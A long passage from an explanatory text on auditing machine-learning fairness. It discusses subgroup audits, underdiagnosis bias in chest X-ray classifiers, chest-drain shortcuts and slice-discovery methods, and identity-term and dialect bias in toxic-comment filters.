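Cherian and Candès' guarantees hold in large samples and only for the groups the auditor included. Very small groups remain a problem. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* handled them with Bayesian estimates, but *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) objects that such estimates may be more accurate but don't support the same statistical and ethical assessment as a confidence interval. Auditors can also supplement scarce labels with unlabelled cases, using a method by Gao and Gronsbell that *Targeted Learning for Inference on Data Fairness* (2025) describes. Researchers have also used synthetic patients to measure how large a gap must be before an audit detects it.

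### When the worst-off group changes from run to run

Even an auditor who tests only a dozen groups can be misled about which one fares worst. In *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, Tomar ran hundreds of audits on four Folktables tasks, using different states, years and random seeds (the numbers that start a program's random choices). The audits compared an ordinary classifier with versions adjusted for fairness, and measured accuracy for each combination of race and sex.

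One adjustment gave each group its own threshold to equalise error rates. It often narrowed a gap by race or by sex while making matters worse for some combination of the two. In 73.4 percent of those cases, the worst-off combination changed after the adjustment. But when Tomar reran the unadjusted classifier with a new seed, the worst-off combination still changed 58.4 percent of the time, so only the difference of 15 points is evidence that the adjustment moved the harm from one group to another. The new seed also changed which people were in the sample, so the 58.4 percent includes sampling error as well as randomness in the method.

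The hardest-hit combination's loss of accuracy also looks smaller when compared with the variation between runs. It typically lost 7.6 points more than the population as a whole, but two runs of the unadjusted classifier already differed by 5.6 points on this measure. With about a dozen combinations, each containing a median of 161 people, at least one is likely to do badly by chance. The adjustment did general harm, lowering accuracy by 13.3 points both for the population and for whichever combination was worst off at the time. Philosophers and lawyers call this levelling down, making groups more equal by making things worse for the better-off without helping the rest.

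Most of these adjusted classifiers were too inaccurate for an auditor to recommend. Of the few within one percentage point of the original's accuracy, 61.7 percent were worse for some combination, which was too close to the 55 percent found in plain reruns to count as a difference. Tomar proposes that auditors report the worst-off group and how often they would identify a different one if they reran the audit. An auditor can check this by rerunning the audit with another seed.

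## Missed diagnoses in chest X-ray classifiers

A hospital could use a chest X-ray classifier to decide whose scan a doctor reads first. If the classifier wrongly labels a sick patient's scan as clear, that patient waits longer for care or gets none. A 2021 study found that this mistake was more common for women, young people, Black and Hispanic patients and patients on low incomes. Other researchers soon questioned whether the study's data could show that the classifiers were biased. X-ray collections also leave out much of what affects a classifier's errors. They usually record age and sex but not whether treatment had already begun, which turned out to matter a great deal.

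### The 2021 study

In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (2021), Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues trained neural networks on each of three public collections of X-rays and on all three combined.

| Collection | Source | Images | Patients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MIMIC-CXR | Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, Boston | 371,858 | 65,079 |
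| CheXpert | Stanford Hospital, California | 223,648 | 64,740 |
| ChestX-ray14 | National Institutes of Health (NIH), Maryland | 112,120 | 30,805 |

Each image has a label for each of about 14 conditions, plus a "no finding" label that applies when none of them is marked as present. The study defined a group's underdiagnosis rate as the share of its diseased X-rays that the classifier labels "no finding":

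P(Ŷ = 1 | group, Y = 0),

where 1 stands for "no finding". This is a false positive rate, because the positive label here means healthy. The opposite mistake, overdiagnosis, is to report disease in a healthy patient.

In the Boston data, underdiagnosis rates were higher for women, patients under 20, Black patients, Hispanic patients and patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes. Rates were often higher still for patients in more than one of these groups. Hispanic women had a higher rate than white women, and the highest rates were among under-20s who were also female, Black or on Medicaid. Women and younger patients also had the highest rates in the Stanford and combined data. In the NIH data, however, the highest rates were among men and people over 80. The NIH hospital admits only patients with illnesses it is studying, and its test set had few people over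 80.

The groups with the most underdiagnosis generally had the least overdiagnosis. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues took this as a sign that the classifiers were biased towards labelling these patients healthy. If the classifiers had simply been less accurate on their X-rays, both errors should have been more common.

Some of the same groups did better on a third measure, the share of "no finding" results that were correct. This share was higher for women than for men, and higher for younger patients than for older ones. Fewer of the younger patients were ill, so a "no finding" result was more likely to be right for them. COMPAS had the same kind of conflict between error rates and the reliability of a flag.

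### Three objections

Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, argued that the study by Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues could not separate a biased model from biased data. In the Stanford data, "no finding" applied to 7 to 9 percent of women over 40, depending on race, and to 14 to 21 percent of women under 40, but the study used one threshold for everybody. If a classifier gives young patients higher "no finding" scores because more of them are healthy, more of the sick ones will cross the threshold too, and fewer of the healthy ones will fall below it. This is the infra-marginality problem again, and it predicts high underdiagnosis together with low overdiagnosis, the same pattern that Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues read as evidence of selective underdiagnosis. The argument is strongest for age, where the differences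 in prevalence are large.

The labels were another weakness. Software had produced them from radiologists' written reports, and its F1 score for "no finding" was only 0.76 on a sample that radiologists checked, where 1 is perfect. Such mistakes can create a gap in underdiagnosis rates between groups even if they are equally common in each. Suppose that 9 percent of Black women over 40 and 21 percent of those under 40 are healthy, and the software wrongly records a disease for one in ten healthy women in both groups. A classifier that read every X-ray correctly would then appear to underdiagnose 1.0 percent of the older women and 2.6 percent of the younger ones.

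The reports may also contain the doctors' own bias. If doctors overlook disease in one group, their mistakes enter both the training data and the test data. A classifier that copied the doctors would then show no disparity, while an accurate one would be marked wrong for finding disease they had missed. For example, if doctors miss disease in 100 of 800 ill patients, the test counts an accurate classifier's diagnoses of those 100 as overdiagnoses. So doctors' underdiagnosis can't by itself make an accurate classifier seem to underdiagnose, and it may have led the study to understate the problem.

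The remedy depends on the cause. Bernhardt and colleagues note that developers can correct for prevalence by reweighting the training data or adjusting thresholds, but that wrong labels probably require experts to relabel the images. In a separate comment, *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias*, Mukherjee, Shen and Liu (2022) raised the problem of confounders, which are other differences between groups that could explain a gap.

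*Nature Medicine* published a reply to both comments in the same year. On several points raised in the comments, the original paper had already taken a position. It accepted that disease was more common in some groups but argued that underdiagnosis rates should still be equal, because an untreated sick patient is harmed no matter how healthy the rest of the group is. It opposed separate thresholds because they are hard to estimate for small groups, depend on racial categories with unclear boundaries, and could cause large gaps in overdiagnosis. It also warned that the labels might reflect doctors' biases and that nobody had checked whether the labelling software worked equally well for every group.

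These positions are compatible with much of the criticism. A hospital may have good reason to reject a classifier that misses more diagnoses in young women, whatever the cause. But the missed diagnoses don't show that the classifier learned to treat young women's X-rays differently, and the 2021 data aren't enough to tell whether it did.

### Tests of a medical foundation model

Later classifiers avoid some of these problems. A foundation model learns from a large, general body of data and can then perform many tasks. CheXzero, for example, learned from Boston X-rays paired with the doctors' reports, without disease labels. To look for pneumonia, it checks whether an X-ray more closely matches a sentence saying the patient has pneumonia or one saying the patient does not.

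Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, tested CheXzero on the same three collections and two more, from Spain and Vietnam. Among the Boston patients, women, people aged 18 to 40 and Black patients again had higher underdiagnosis rates. The rates for women aged 18 to 40 and women over 80 differed by around 20 percentage points. In the Spanish data, the researchers examined 48 findings that the model detected reasonably well. Miss rates differed between men and women by more than 5 points for 31 of these findings, and between the youngest adults and the over-80s by more than 20 points for 45. Some of these figures are based on few patients. The largest sex gap, 24.1 points, was for multiple nodules, which appeared in only 102 images.

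They also compared the model with three radiologists on 666 Stanford X-rays that other radiologists had labelled by hand, so the objection about labelling software doesn't apply. The model was about as accurate as the radiologists, or better, but had larger gaps between groups. Because the radiologists read X-rays from the same patients, differences in disease prevalence don't make gaps as large as the model's inevitable.

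Yang and colleagues report p-values as small as 10⁻²⁰⁶, but the comparison is less certain than these suggest. The values are probably so small because a computer resampled the 666 test images many times. If the test set has the same makeup as the full Stanford collection, it includes only about 15 images of Black women, and not all of them would show the disease in question.

Training CheXzero without disease labels did not clearly make it fairer. A conventional classifier of similar accuracy had larger gaps between demographic groups on the Boston data but generally smaller ones elsewhere. Giving CheXzero the patient's sex, race or age narrowed the gaps for some conditions but not for pneumonia.

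The researchers then tested whether the model's internal representation of an X-ray contained demographic information. A simple program using this representation could tell Black patients from others with an AUC of 0.78. This means that, given a random Black patient and a random patient from the other group, the program had a 78% chance of scoring the Black patient as more likely to be Black, compared with 50% for guessing. Radiologists looking at the same X-rays did only slightly better than guessing. CheXzero could therefore treat patients differently by race, but the test doesn't establish that it does.

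### Patients who already had a chest drain

All these audits compare recorded groups. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) looks for unrecorded ones. Hidden stratification occurs when a label such as "collapsed lung" covers several kinds of case and a classifier does much worse on some of them, but its overall performance figures don't show this.

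A classifier detected collapsed lungs in the NIH X-rays with an AUC of 0.87. A radiologist reviewed its errors and noticed that many of the patients it missed had no chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to let out the trapped air. The radiologist then recorded which patients had a drain. The classifier's AUC was 0.94 for collapsed lungs with a drain and 0.77 for those without.

A drain is the treatment for a collapsed lung, so its presence on an X-ray means that a doctor has already made the diagnosis. It is also easier to see than the faint edge of the lung. In the test set, 80 percent of the collapsed lungs had a drain, so a program that looked only for drains would find those cases, all in patients already being treated, and miss the other 20 percent. The real classifier did better than that, but it gave lower scores to patients without a drain. Researchers call this shortcut learning,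 in which a model relies on a feature that goes along with the right answer in its training data but isn't part of what it is supposed to detect.

These missed diagnoses are serious because an untreated collapsed lung can kill, while a treated one is usually harmless. Testing on more X-rays from the same source wouldn't expose the problem, since most of the new cases would have drains too.

Hidden stratification can also occur without shortcuts. Another classifier found 98.1 percent of hip fractures overall but only 90.0 percent of subtle ones, which were rare in the data and hard to see. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues describe three ways to find such groups. Experts can list and label the subtypes in advance, but may leave out an important one. They can study the classifier's mistakes, as the radiologist did, but may miss a rare pattern. Or a program can sort the images into clusters and compare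 their error rates. When the researchers tried this on the images of collapsed lungs, drains appeared in 17 percent of images in the high-error cluster and 84 percent in the low-error cluster. The method did little to separate the subtypes in a set of bone X-rays.

### How Domino finds and names a slice

Because an X-ray has no column for "chest drain", slice discovery on images has to find the group first and then work out what its members have in common. Domino, which Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, introduced, does this in three steps:

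1. **Embed.** A separate model turns each image into a vector, a list of numbers, so that similar images get similar vectors. This model learned from images paired with text, and it converts text into vectors of the same kind. A photograph of a bird therefore ends up close to the words "a photo of a bird".
2. **Slice.** Domino fits a Gaussian mixture model, which treats the data as a set of overlapping clusters and estimates how likely each image is to belong to each cluster. The fit takes into account the true labels and the classifier's predictions as well as the vectors. Images tend to share a cluster if they look alike and the classifier made the same mistake on them.
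3. **Describe.** Domino searches for text whose vector is close to the cluster's and offers it as a description.

For the collapsed-lung classifier, the second step should gather missed patients without drains into one cluster, and the third should produce something like "no chest drain".

To measure how often this works, Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 test cases from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity, each with a known high-error slice. Some slices were rare in the training data, some had many wrong labels, and some arose because the label was correlated with an irrelevant feature, as collapsed lungs are with drains. Domino identified 36 percent of the slices, about 12 percentage points more than earlier methods, and named the slice exactly in 35 percent of cases.

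The scoring takes the ten images that most clearly belong to a discovered slice and counts how many are in the true slice. This is lenient because a method can succeed with ten good examples and still miss most of the true slice.

*Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (Yu, Zou and colleagues, 2025) compared three published methods, Domino, Spotlight and PlaneSpot, with its own, MCSD. The table shows the average percentage of those ten images that were in the true slice.

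| Method | Rare slices | Wrong labels | Irrelevant feature |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PlaneSpot | 18.1 | 29.4 | 26.1 |
| Spotlight | 28.7 | 43.2 | 32.3 |
| Domino | 52.5 | 51.7 | 36.2 |
| MCSD | 61.1 | 60.6 | 47.4 |

MCSD links each image to its nearest neighbours and looks for a set of images with high error and many links to one another. It chooses a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1 for each image so as to maximise

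Σᵢ wᵢlᵢ + λ Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢwⱼqᵢⱼ,

where lᵢ is the classifier's error on image i, and qᵢⱼ is 1 if image j is one of its nearest neighbours and 0 otherwise. The user sets λ, which determines how much similarity counts, and the maximum size of the slice. Both MCSD and Domino did worst on irrelevant features, the kind of fault behind the missed collapsed lungs.

### Starting from the words

Domino's descriptions can be meaningless. *HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025) cites an example from earlier research, "a photo of setup by banana". HiBug2 therefore reverses Domino's order and describes the images before slicing them. It prompts GPT, a general-purpose AI model, to suggest attributes of the main object, the background and the whole image, such as colour, surroundings and lighting. GPT then tags every image for each attribute, which produces a table. HiBug2 searches combinations of tags much as SliceLine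 searches columns, dropping any combination with fewer than 10 images.

Every slice then has a clear description, and the search runs 510 times as fast as checking all combinations. HiBug2 found about 500 slices with high error in CLIP, a widely used image model. But because slices can be as small as 10 images, many could be false alarms from multiple testing. The program also depends on its tags, so it would find the chest-drain problem only if GPT generated a question about drains and could recognise one.

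Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *CB-SLICE*, object that both approaches get their explanations from an outside model, which may have nothing to do with how the classifier reached its answer. CB-SLICE works on concept bottleneck models, which first estimate whether each of a list of concepts is present and then predict the label from those estimates alone. An auditor can change one concept and see how the prediction responds. The method scores each concept by

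(1 − c) × D(prediction if absent, prediction) + c × D(prediction if present, prediction),

where c is the model's estimate of the probability that the concept is present, and D measures how far the new prediction is from the original. It keeps the concepts with the highest scores, clusters the misclassified images by them, and names each cluster after the concepts that most affect which images belong to it.

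On several benchmarks, CB-SLICE recovered known biases better than earlier methods. It works only on classifiers with this design, and it can describe a failure only in terms of the concepts on the model's list, which experts may supply or a program may discover. The score may also overlook some shortcuts. Suppose a model correctly detects that a patient has no drain and wrongly classifies the lung as normal. If it gives a 98 percent probability that there is no drain, c is 0.02, so the large change that a drain would make to the prediction is weighted by only 0.02. The drain could then score lower than a less important concept for which the model's prediction is less certain.

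### Whether people draw the right conclusion

A slice is useful only if someone can correctly say what is wrong with it. Earlier studies mostly tested whether people could describe a slice, without checking whether the description was true. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, checked people's descriptions using a program that detects objects in everyday photographs. They showed 15 people 40 slices from Domino and PlaneSpot, along with sets of random mistakes for comparison. For each one they saw, participants described a group of photographs on which they thought the program did badly. The researchers then collected other photographs matching each of the 180 descriptions and measured the program's accuracy on them.

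Participants' descriptions were correct more often for slices from Domino and PlaneSpot than for randomly chosen mistakes, though some were still wrong. Different people often described the same slice differently. The number of images in a slice that matched a description was not significantly associated with whether the description was correct. This is surprising because developers of these tools commonly treat a slice as a success when its images clearly belong together.

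Such a slice can mislead. Suppose it contains 20 stop signs that the program missed, all in snow. If the data include 200 snowy stop signs and the program found the other 180, it is 90 percent accurate in snow, which may be no worse than its accuracy elsewhere. The slice doesn't show this because it leaves out the successes. A company that responded by collecting more photographs of snow would waste its money and, as Johnson and colleagues warn, could make the program worse for other groups. Testing each description on new images, including ones the program got right, guards against this mistake.

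Another approach involves a person during the search. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) tests this on online comments, which a language model turns into vectors. The program selects comments whose membership of a slice is uncertain, and a person labels them. For the slice of comments that had drawn the reaction "disagree", labels on 250 of 12,504 comments were enough to predict membership with 85.8 percent accuracy. Slices with distinctive vocabulary, such as comments about women or Christians, were easier to learn than slices based on readers' reactions. The method refines a slice that someone already suspects, so it is less help in finding one that nobody has thought of.

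### From chest drains to a gap between men and women

Chest drains also help explain a disparity by sex. Researchers found that X-ray classifiers detected some diseases better in men and others better in women, even when trained on equal numbers of men and women. One team tested whether breast tissue obscuring the lungs caused the disparity and rejected that explanation.

*Slicing Through Bias* (Olesen, Weng and colleagues, 2024) applied slice discovery to collapsed-lung classifiers trained on the NIH and Stanford data. The best and worst slices differed in how many patients had drains. The classifiers predicted a collapsed lung with higher confidence when a drain was present, in both sexes and whether or not the lung had collapsed.

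A classifier that uses drains as a shortcut for detecting a collapsed lung can put men at a disadvantage in one hospital and women in another, because the share of patients with a drain can differ by sex. In the Stanford sample, about half of the men and half of the women with a collapsed lung had a drain. Among patients without a collapsed lung, 23.0 percent of men had a drain, compared with 14.7 percent of women. On these figures, a program that looked only for drains would have an AUC of 0.64 for men and 0.68 for women, even though it did not use sex. In the NIH sample, 49.5 percent of men with a collapsed lung had a drain, compared with 42.8 percent of women, so the same program would miss a larger share of women.

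The researchers then tested the Stanford classifiers on patients chosen so that drains were equally common in both sexes. The gap in AUC, which had been statistically significant (p < 0.001), no longer was (p > 0.1). This is good evidence that drains caused much of the gap, and stronger evidence than the slices alone. It doesn't prove they caused all of it, because a gap too small to detect may remain, and the patients in the best and worst slices also differed in their other illnesses. The drain labels are also uncertain, because some came from people without medical training, and Oakden-Rayner and colleagues had found drains in a much larger share of the NIH cases.

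The slice that explained the gap was defined by a medical device, the drain, and sex mattered only because men and women differed in how often they had one. The gap still disadvantages one sex, but this explanation suggests a better fix. Stopping the classifier from relying on drains could help both sexes, whereas methods that force equal performance often do so by lowering performance for the better-off group. The slice doesn't explain why drains were less common in some women. If doctors were slower to treat those women, a classifier that relied on drains would perpetuate the delay.

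Some failures appear only when a personal characteristic and an image condition occur together. In *CIFA*, Aslam, Alsayed and colleagues (2026) audited programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. They tested combinations of attributes such as race and age with lighting, image quality and accessories such as glasses. Accuracy for the worst combination was up to 26.4 percentage points below overall accuracy. Picking the worst of many small groups exaggerates such gaps, but several retraining methods did not consistently remove them.

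Olesen and colleagues also examined atelectasis, in which part of a lung loses its air. Among patients without the condition, heart-monitor cables appeared in 95 percent of the images the researchers checked from the worst slice and 10 percent of those from the best. They could spot both cables and drains by eye, but CheXzero's representation of an X-ray contained information about race that radiologists could barely detect. If a classifier relied on a signal like that, the patients in the resulting slice might appear to have nothing in common.

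## Tracing false alarms in toxic-comment filters to training data

Websites use toxic-comment classifiers to remove abusive comments or pass them to human moderators. A false positive silences someone who did nothing wrong, and a false negative leaves abuse in place. An X-ray classifier can rely on a signal that no radiologist sees, but comment classifiers work with words, so an auditor who suspects that a particular word causes mistakes can count how often it appears in the training data.

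Researchers at Jigsaw, a subsidiary of Google's parent company, traced one kind of false alarm to the training data and partly fixed it by adding data. A later study found that classifiers also raised false alarms about African American English. More data of the same kind would not have fixed that problem, because part of it came from the labels.

### Counting a word

In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) trained a classifier on 127,820 comments from the pages where Wikipedia editors discuss articles. Human raters had judged whether each comment was toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough to make someone likely to leave the discussion. Early versions of the classifier gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man".

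The researchers listed 51 identity terms and compared how often each one appeared in toxic comments and in all comments. The last column below is an estimate that assumes 9.6 percent of the training comments were toxic, as in the test data.

| Term | Toxic comments containing it | All comments containing it | Comments with the term that were toxic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gay | 3% | 0.5% | about 58% |
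| queer | 0.3% | 0.06% | about 48% |
| homosexual | 0.8% | 0.2% | about 38% |
| muslim | 0.2% | 0.1% | about 19% |
| white | 0.9% | 0.7% | about 12% |
| atheist | 0.09% | 0.1% | about 9% |

More than half of the comments containing "gay" were toxic, so a classifier could reduce its training error by treating the word as a sign of toxicity. It had only about 270 harmless comments with the word from which to learn to tell insults from self-descriptions by their context. Toxic comments also tend to be short, so a short, harmless comment containing "gay" had two features that the classifier associated with abuse.

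### Adding harmless examples

If the imbalance caused the false alarms, correcting it should reduce them. Dixon and colleagues added non-toxic text containing the worst-affected terms until the toxic share of comments with each term matched that of the whole dataset at each comment length. They took the text from Wikipedia articles, which they assumed were non-toxic, and checked 1,000 samples, of which 99.5 percent were. They added 4,620 samples in all, and on the rounded figures above, "gay" alone would need about 3,200.

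Any extra text might have improved the classifier, so the researchers also trained a control version with 4,620 random samples from Wikipedia articles. They trained each version ten times.

For the test, they inserted the identity terms into templates such as "I am a [term] person, ask me anything" (harmless) and "I hate all [term]" (toxic). This produced 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic. Every term appears in the same sentences, so none has harder cases than another. The researchers then added up how far each term's false positive rate was from the overall rate:

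Σₜ |FPR − FPRₜ|,

where FPRₜ is the rate for sentences containing term t. They did the same for false negatives. The threshold was the score at which the two kinds of error were equally common on ordinary comments.

| | Original | Random text added | Balancing text added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sum of false positive differences | 74.13 | 77.72 | 52.94 |
| Sum of false negative differences | 36.73 | 36.91 | 30.73 |
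| AUC on ordinary comments | 0.960 | 0.957 | 0.959 |
| AUC on template sentences | 0.952 | 0.946 | 0.960 |

With 51 terms, the sum for a single run can't exceed 51, so these figures probably cover all ten runs. If so, a term's false positive rate differed from the overall rate by an average of 14.5 percentage points before the repair and 10.4 after it. Adding random text did not help, which is good evidence that the imbalance was a cause. But balancing removed less than a third of the variation. The added passages came from an encyclopedia, so they may have taught the classifier little about how people use these words in conversation.

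Dixon and colleagues also wanted a measure that did not depend on a threshold. An ordinary AUC, calculated separately for each term, can miss a bias against one term. They imagine a classifier that ranks toxic comments above harmless ones equally well whether the comments contain "tall", "average" or "short" (an AUC of 0.93 each time), but gives higher scores to everything containing "short". The British police face-search program seems to have had a similar fault, giving higher similarity scores to some groups. Dixon and colleagues therefore calculate a "pinned AUC" on a mix of comments containing one term and an equal number drawn from the whole dataset. It is 0.79 for "short" and 0.84 for the other two words, which reveals the bias. On this measure too, the balanced classifier varied less between terms.

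A follow-up, *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019), used real comments and found more bias than the templates had revealed. It also supported the diagnosis that imbalanced training data caused the bias. The imbalance had been greatest among short comments, which showed the most bias before the repair and improved clearly after it.

Whether a biased score harms anyone depends on how a website uses it. If the site deletes high-scoring comments, people who write about being gay are more likely to have harmless comments deleted. Dixon and colleagues point out that if moderators instead review every comment before publication, starting with the highest scores, harmless comments containing "gay" would appear sooner than others.

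### False alarms about a dialect

African American English is a dialect common among African Americans, though not all of them use it and some other people do. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from Perspective, Jigsaw's public toxicity-scoring service. Perspective scored "I saw him yesterday" at 6 percent and "I saw his ass yesterday" at 95 percent, although speakers of the dialect understand both as harmless.

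Sap and colleagues trained classifiers on two collections of tweets that crowdworkers had labelled, one with 24,783 tweets and the other with 99,996. Neither collection recorded the users' race, so the researchers estimated each tweet's dialect from its words. They did this with a model built from 60 million tweets with known locations and census data on who lived there.

| | African American English | White-aligned English |
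| --- | --- | --- |
| Smaller collection: false positive rate for "offensive" | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Smaller collection: accuracy | 94.3% | 87.5% |
| Larger collection: false positive rate for "abusive" | 26.0% | 4.5% |
| Larger collection: accuracy | 81.4% | 82.7% |

In the smaller collection, the classifier was more accurate on African American English even though false alarms were five times as common in that dialect. Crowdworkers had labelled 77 percent of the collection as offensive, and an even higher share of the African American English in it, so a classifier that flagged nearly everything in the dialect would usually match their labels.

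The researchers then ran the same classifiers on tweets from other sources. The one trained on the smaller collection gave tweets in African American English an average 38.7 percent probability of being offensive, compared with 18.5 percent for tweets in white-aligned English. For tweets by users who had stated their race in a survey, the averages were 20.0 percent for African Americans and 13.5 percent for white people. These tweets had no labels, so the comparison assumes that neither group's tweets are more offensive on average, as Sap and colleagues acknowledge. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) found the same kind of bias in classifiers trained on five Twitter datasets.

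A list of words had partly fixed the problem for "gay". To test whether individual words also explained the link between dialect and labels, Sap and colleagues recalculated it after dropping all tweets that contained a given word, and repeated this for every word in the vocabulary. Almost all the correlations remained, which suggests that a word list would not fix most of this problem. The exception was the "hateful" label in the larger collection, where most of the link came from variants of one reclaimed slur.

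### When annotators know the dialect

To find out whether the labels themselves were at fault, Sap and colleagues had new crowdworkers rate 1,351 of the tweets. One set of workers saw only the text. Another also saw the estimated dialect, and a third saw the author's likely race. Five people in each set rated every tweet. For tweets in African American English, they answered the question of whether the tweet could offend anyone as follows:

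| Workers saw | Yes | Maybe | No |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text only | 42.5% | 25.1% | 32.3% |
| Text and dialect | 33.1% | 22.7% | 44.1% |
| Text and likely race | 30.1% | 28.4% | 41.4% |

When asked whether the tweet offended them personally, people answered "yes" 26.9 percent of the time when they saw only the text and 18.0 percent of the time when they also saw the author's likely race. The dialect information made no statistically significant difference to their answers.

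The tweets were the same each time, so the labels depended partly on what annotators knew about the speaker. The experiment can't establish which labels were right. Annotators also read in the extra instructions that certain words are usually less toxic when a member of a minority uses them, and some may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced. About three-quarters of the annotators were white.

Annotators also disagreed. Two workers agreed 76 percent of the time on whether a tweet could offend anyone. Their kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.48, and it fell to 0.30 for whether the tweet offended them personally. The usual practice of taking a majority vote hides this disagreement. If three of five annotators find a tweet offensive, it is labelled offensive in the training data, even though the two who were outvoted may be the ones who know the dialect.

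Disagreement between annotators is also systematic. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) cites a later study by Sap and others in which annotators with more racist beliefs were more likely to call African American English toxic and less likely to call anti-Black language toxic. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) reports that attitudes to reclaimed language vary within communities, so recruiting annotators from the affected community may not resolve the disagreement.

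### Why more of the same labels would not help

A classifier learns to predict the label an annotator would give. Suppose annotators wrongly mark 30 percent of harmless tweets in African American English as offensive, and 10 percent of harmless tweets in other English. Training on more tweets labelled the same way helps the classifier estimate those rates more precisely but does not change them. The raters of the Wikipedia comments, by contrast, had mostly recognised harmless uses of "gay". The data contained too few comments with such uses, so adding more helped.

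The wrong labels also distort the audit, as they could with the chest X-rays. Suppose annotators wrongly marked 300 of 1,000 harmless tweets in the dialect as offensive, and the classifier flags all 300 and 46 percent of the other 700. Those 300 flags would count as correct, so the measured false positive rate would be 46 percent. The true rate would be 62 percent, because the classifier flagged 622 of the 1,000 harmless tweets. The rates that Sap and colleagues measured may therefore be too low.

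Dixon and colleagues could also take harmless text from Wikipedia articles without asking annotators to label it. Those articles aren't written in African American English, so for that dialect somebody has to relabel tweets and decide whose judgement of what is offensive should count.

The two faults can occur together. The smaller Twitter collection began with a search for terms from a database of hate speech, so harmless tweets in the dialect may have been scarce as well as mislabelled. Adding correctly labelled ones might then narrow the gap. But scarcity is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Sabadin and colleagues point out that African American English is a variety of English, the language for which developers have the most data.

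### The swap test

Both audits compared error rates across different groups of texts. Another method takes a single sentence, changes only the identity term and compares the scores. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, report that a toxicity classifier gave "Some people are gay" a 98 percent probability of being toxic and "Some people are straight" 2 percent. In their definition, a classifier f passes if

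|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ε

for every sentence x and every version x′ with a different identity term, where ε is the largest difference the auditor will tolerate. *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases* (2019) applies the same idea to people's names, and finds undesirable biases towards the names of some well-known people.

The swap test needs no labels, as long as the two sentences should get the same score. It also detects differences that do not yet cause errors. If a harmless sentence scores 0.05 with "straight" and 0.45 with "gay", a website with a threshold of 0.5 would allow both versions, but one with a threshold of 0.4 would block the version with "gay".

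Swapping identity terms can also reveal faults that the test data do not. Suppose every harmless comment containing "gay" in the data is about marriage law, and the classifier has learned to treat "marriage" as a sign that a comment is harmless. Its error rates may then be equal for "gay" and "straight", which meets equalized odds, but it might still flag "My brother is gay" and pass "My brother is straight". Conversely, Garg and colleagues note that a classifier may give identical scores to both versions of every sentence and still make most of its mistakes on the subjects that one group tends to discuss. Swapping "gay" for "straight" also would not reveal a bias against a dialect, since both versions would be in that dialect.

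Some sentences shouldn't get the same score even though they differ only in the group they mention. "That's so gay" is a common insult, unlike "That's so straight." A stereotype may be abusive about one group and meaningless about another, and a classifier made to score both versions alike could leave the more vulnerable group with less protection. Garg and colleagues reasoned that such cases are rarer among harmless comments, so they focused on harmless comments and simple template sentences.

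Repairs face the same difficulty. Replacing every identity term with one placeholder guarantees that swapping terms won't change the classifier's score, but the classifier can then no longer tell "That's so gay" from "That's so straight". Garg and colleagues also tried penalising the classifier during training for scoring swapped versions of a comment differently. Both methods reduced these differences without harming overall performance, though they sometimes reduced one kind of error while increasing the other.

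A fair test for dialect bias compares two versions of a whole text, one in each dialect. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) used such pairs to test reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training. The models matched human preferences 4 percent less often on texts in African American dialect than on those in white mainstream dialect. *Who Speaks Matters* (2024) instead added markers of the speaker's ethnicity, and found that this sometimes changed whether four language models classified a text as hateful.

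### Commercial filters and language models

Commercial moderation services still had these well-known faults in 2024, when *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) tested five of them. In one dataset, Google's service flagged 385 of 400 sentences about Jewish people. Half of the 400 were harmless, so it wrongly flagged at least 185 of those 200. In a swap test, sentences about LGBTQIA+ people scored worse than their counterparts on every service. The word "gay" raised the score by 0.24 on average, and the broader label "LGBTQ+" by 0.05. Sentences about Asian and Latino people received little or no such penalty.

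Two of the researchers then read a sample of 928 false positives, with the help of a program that estimates how much each word contributed to the score. They attributed the mistakes to these causes, among others:

| Share of each service's false positives | Amazon | OpenAI | Google | Microsoft | Perspective |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral mention of a group | 20% | 15% | 18% | 27% | 6% |
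| Descriptive statement | 16% | 12% | 35% | 9% | 16% |
| Reply opposing hate speech | 9% | 6% | 9% | 7% | 9% |
| Dialect | 7% | 7% | 1% | 6% | 5% |
| Reclaimed slur | 6% | 10% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Hateful after all | 3% | 10% | 3% | 2% | 13% |
| Unsure | 10% | 13% | 17% | 9% | 11% |

In up to 13 percent of cases, the researchers thought the service was right and the dataset's label was wrong. The percentages also depend on what the datasets contain, so the services may handle dialect poorly even though the figures for it are low.

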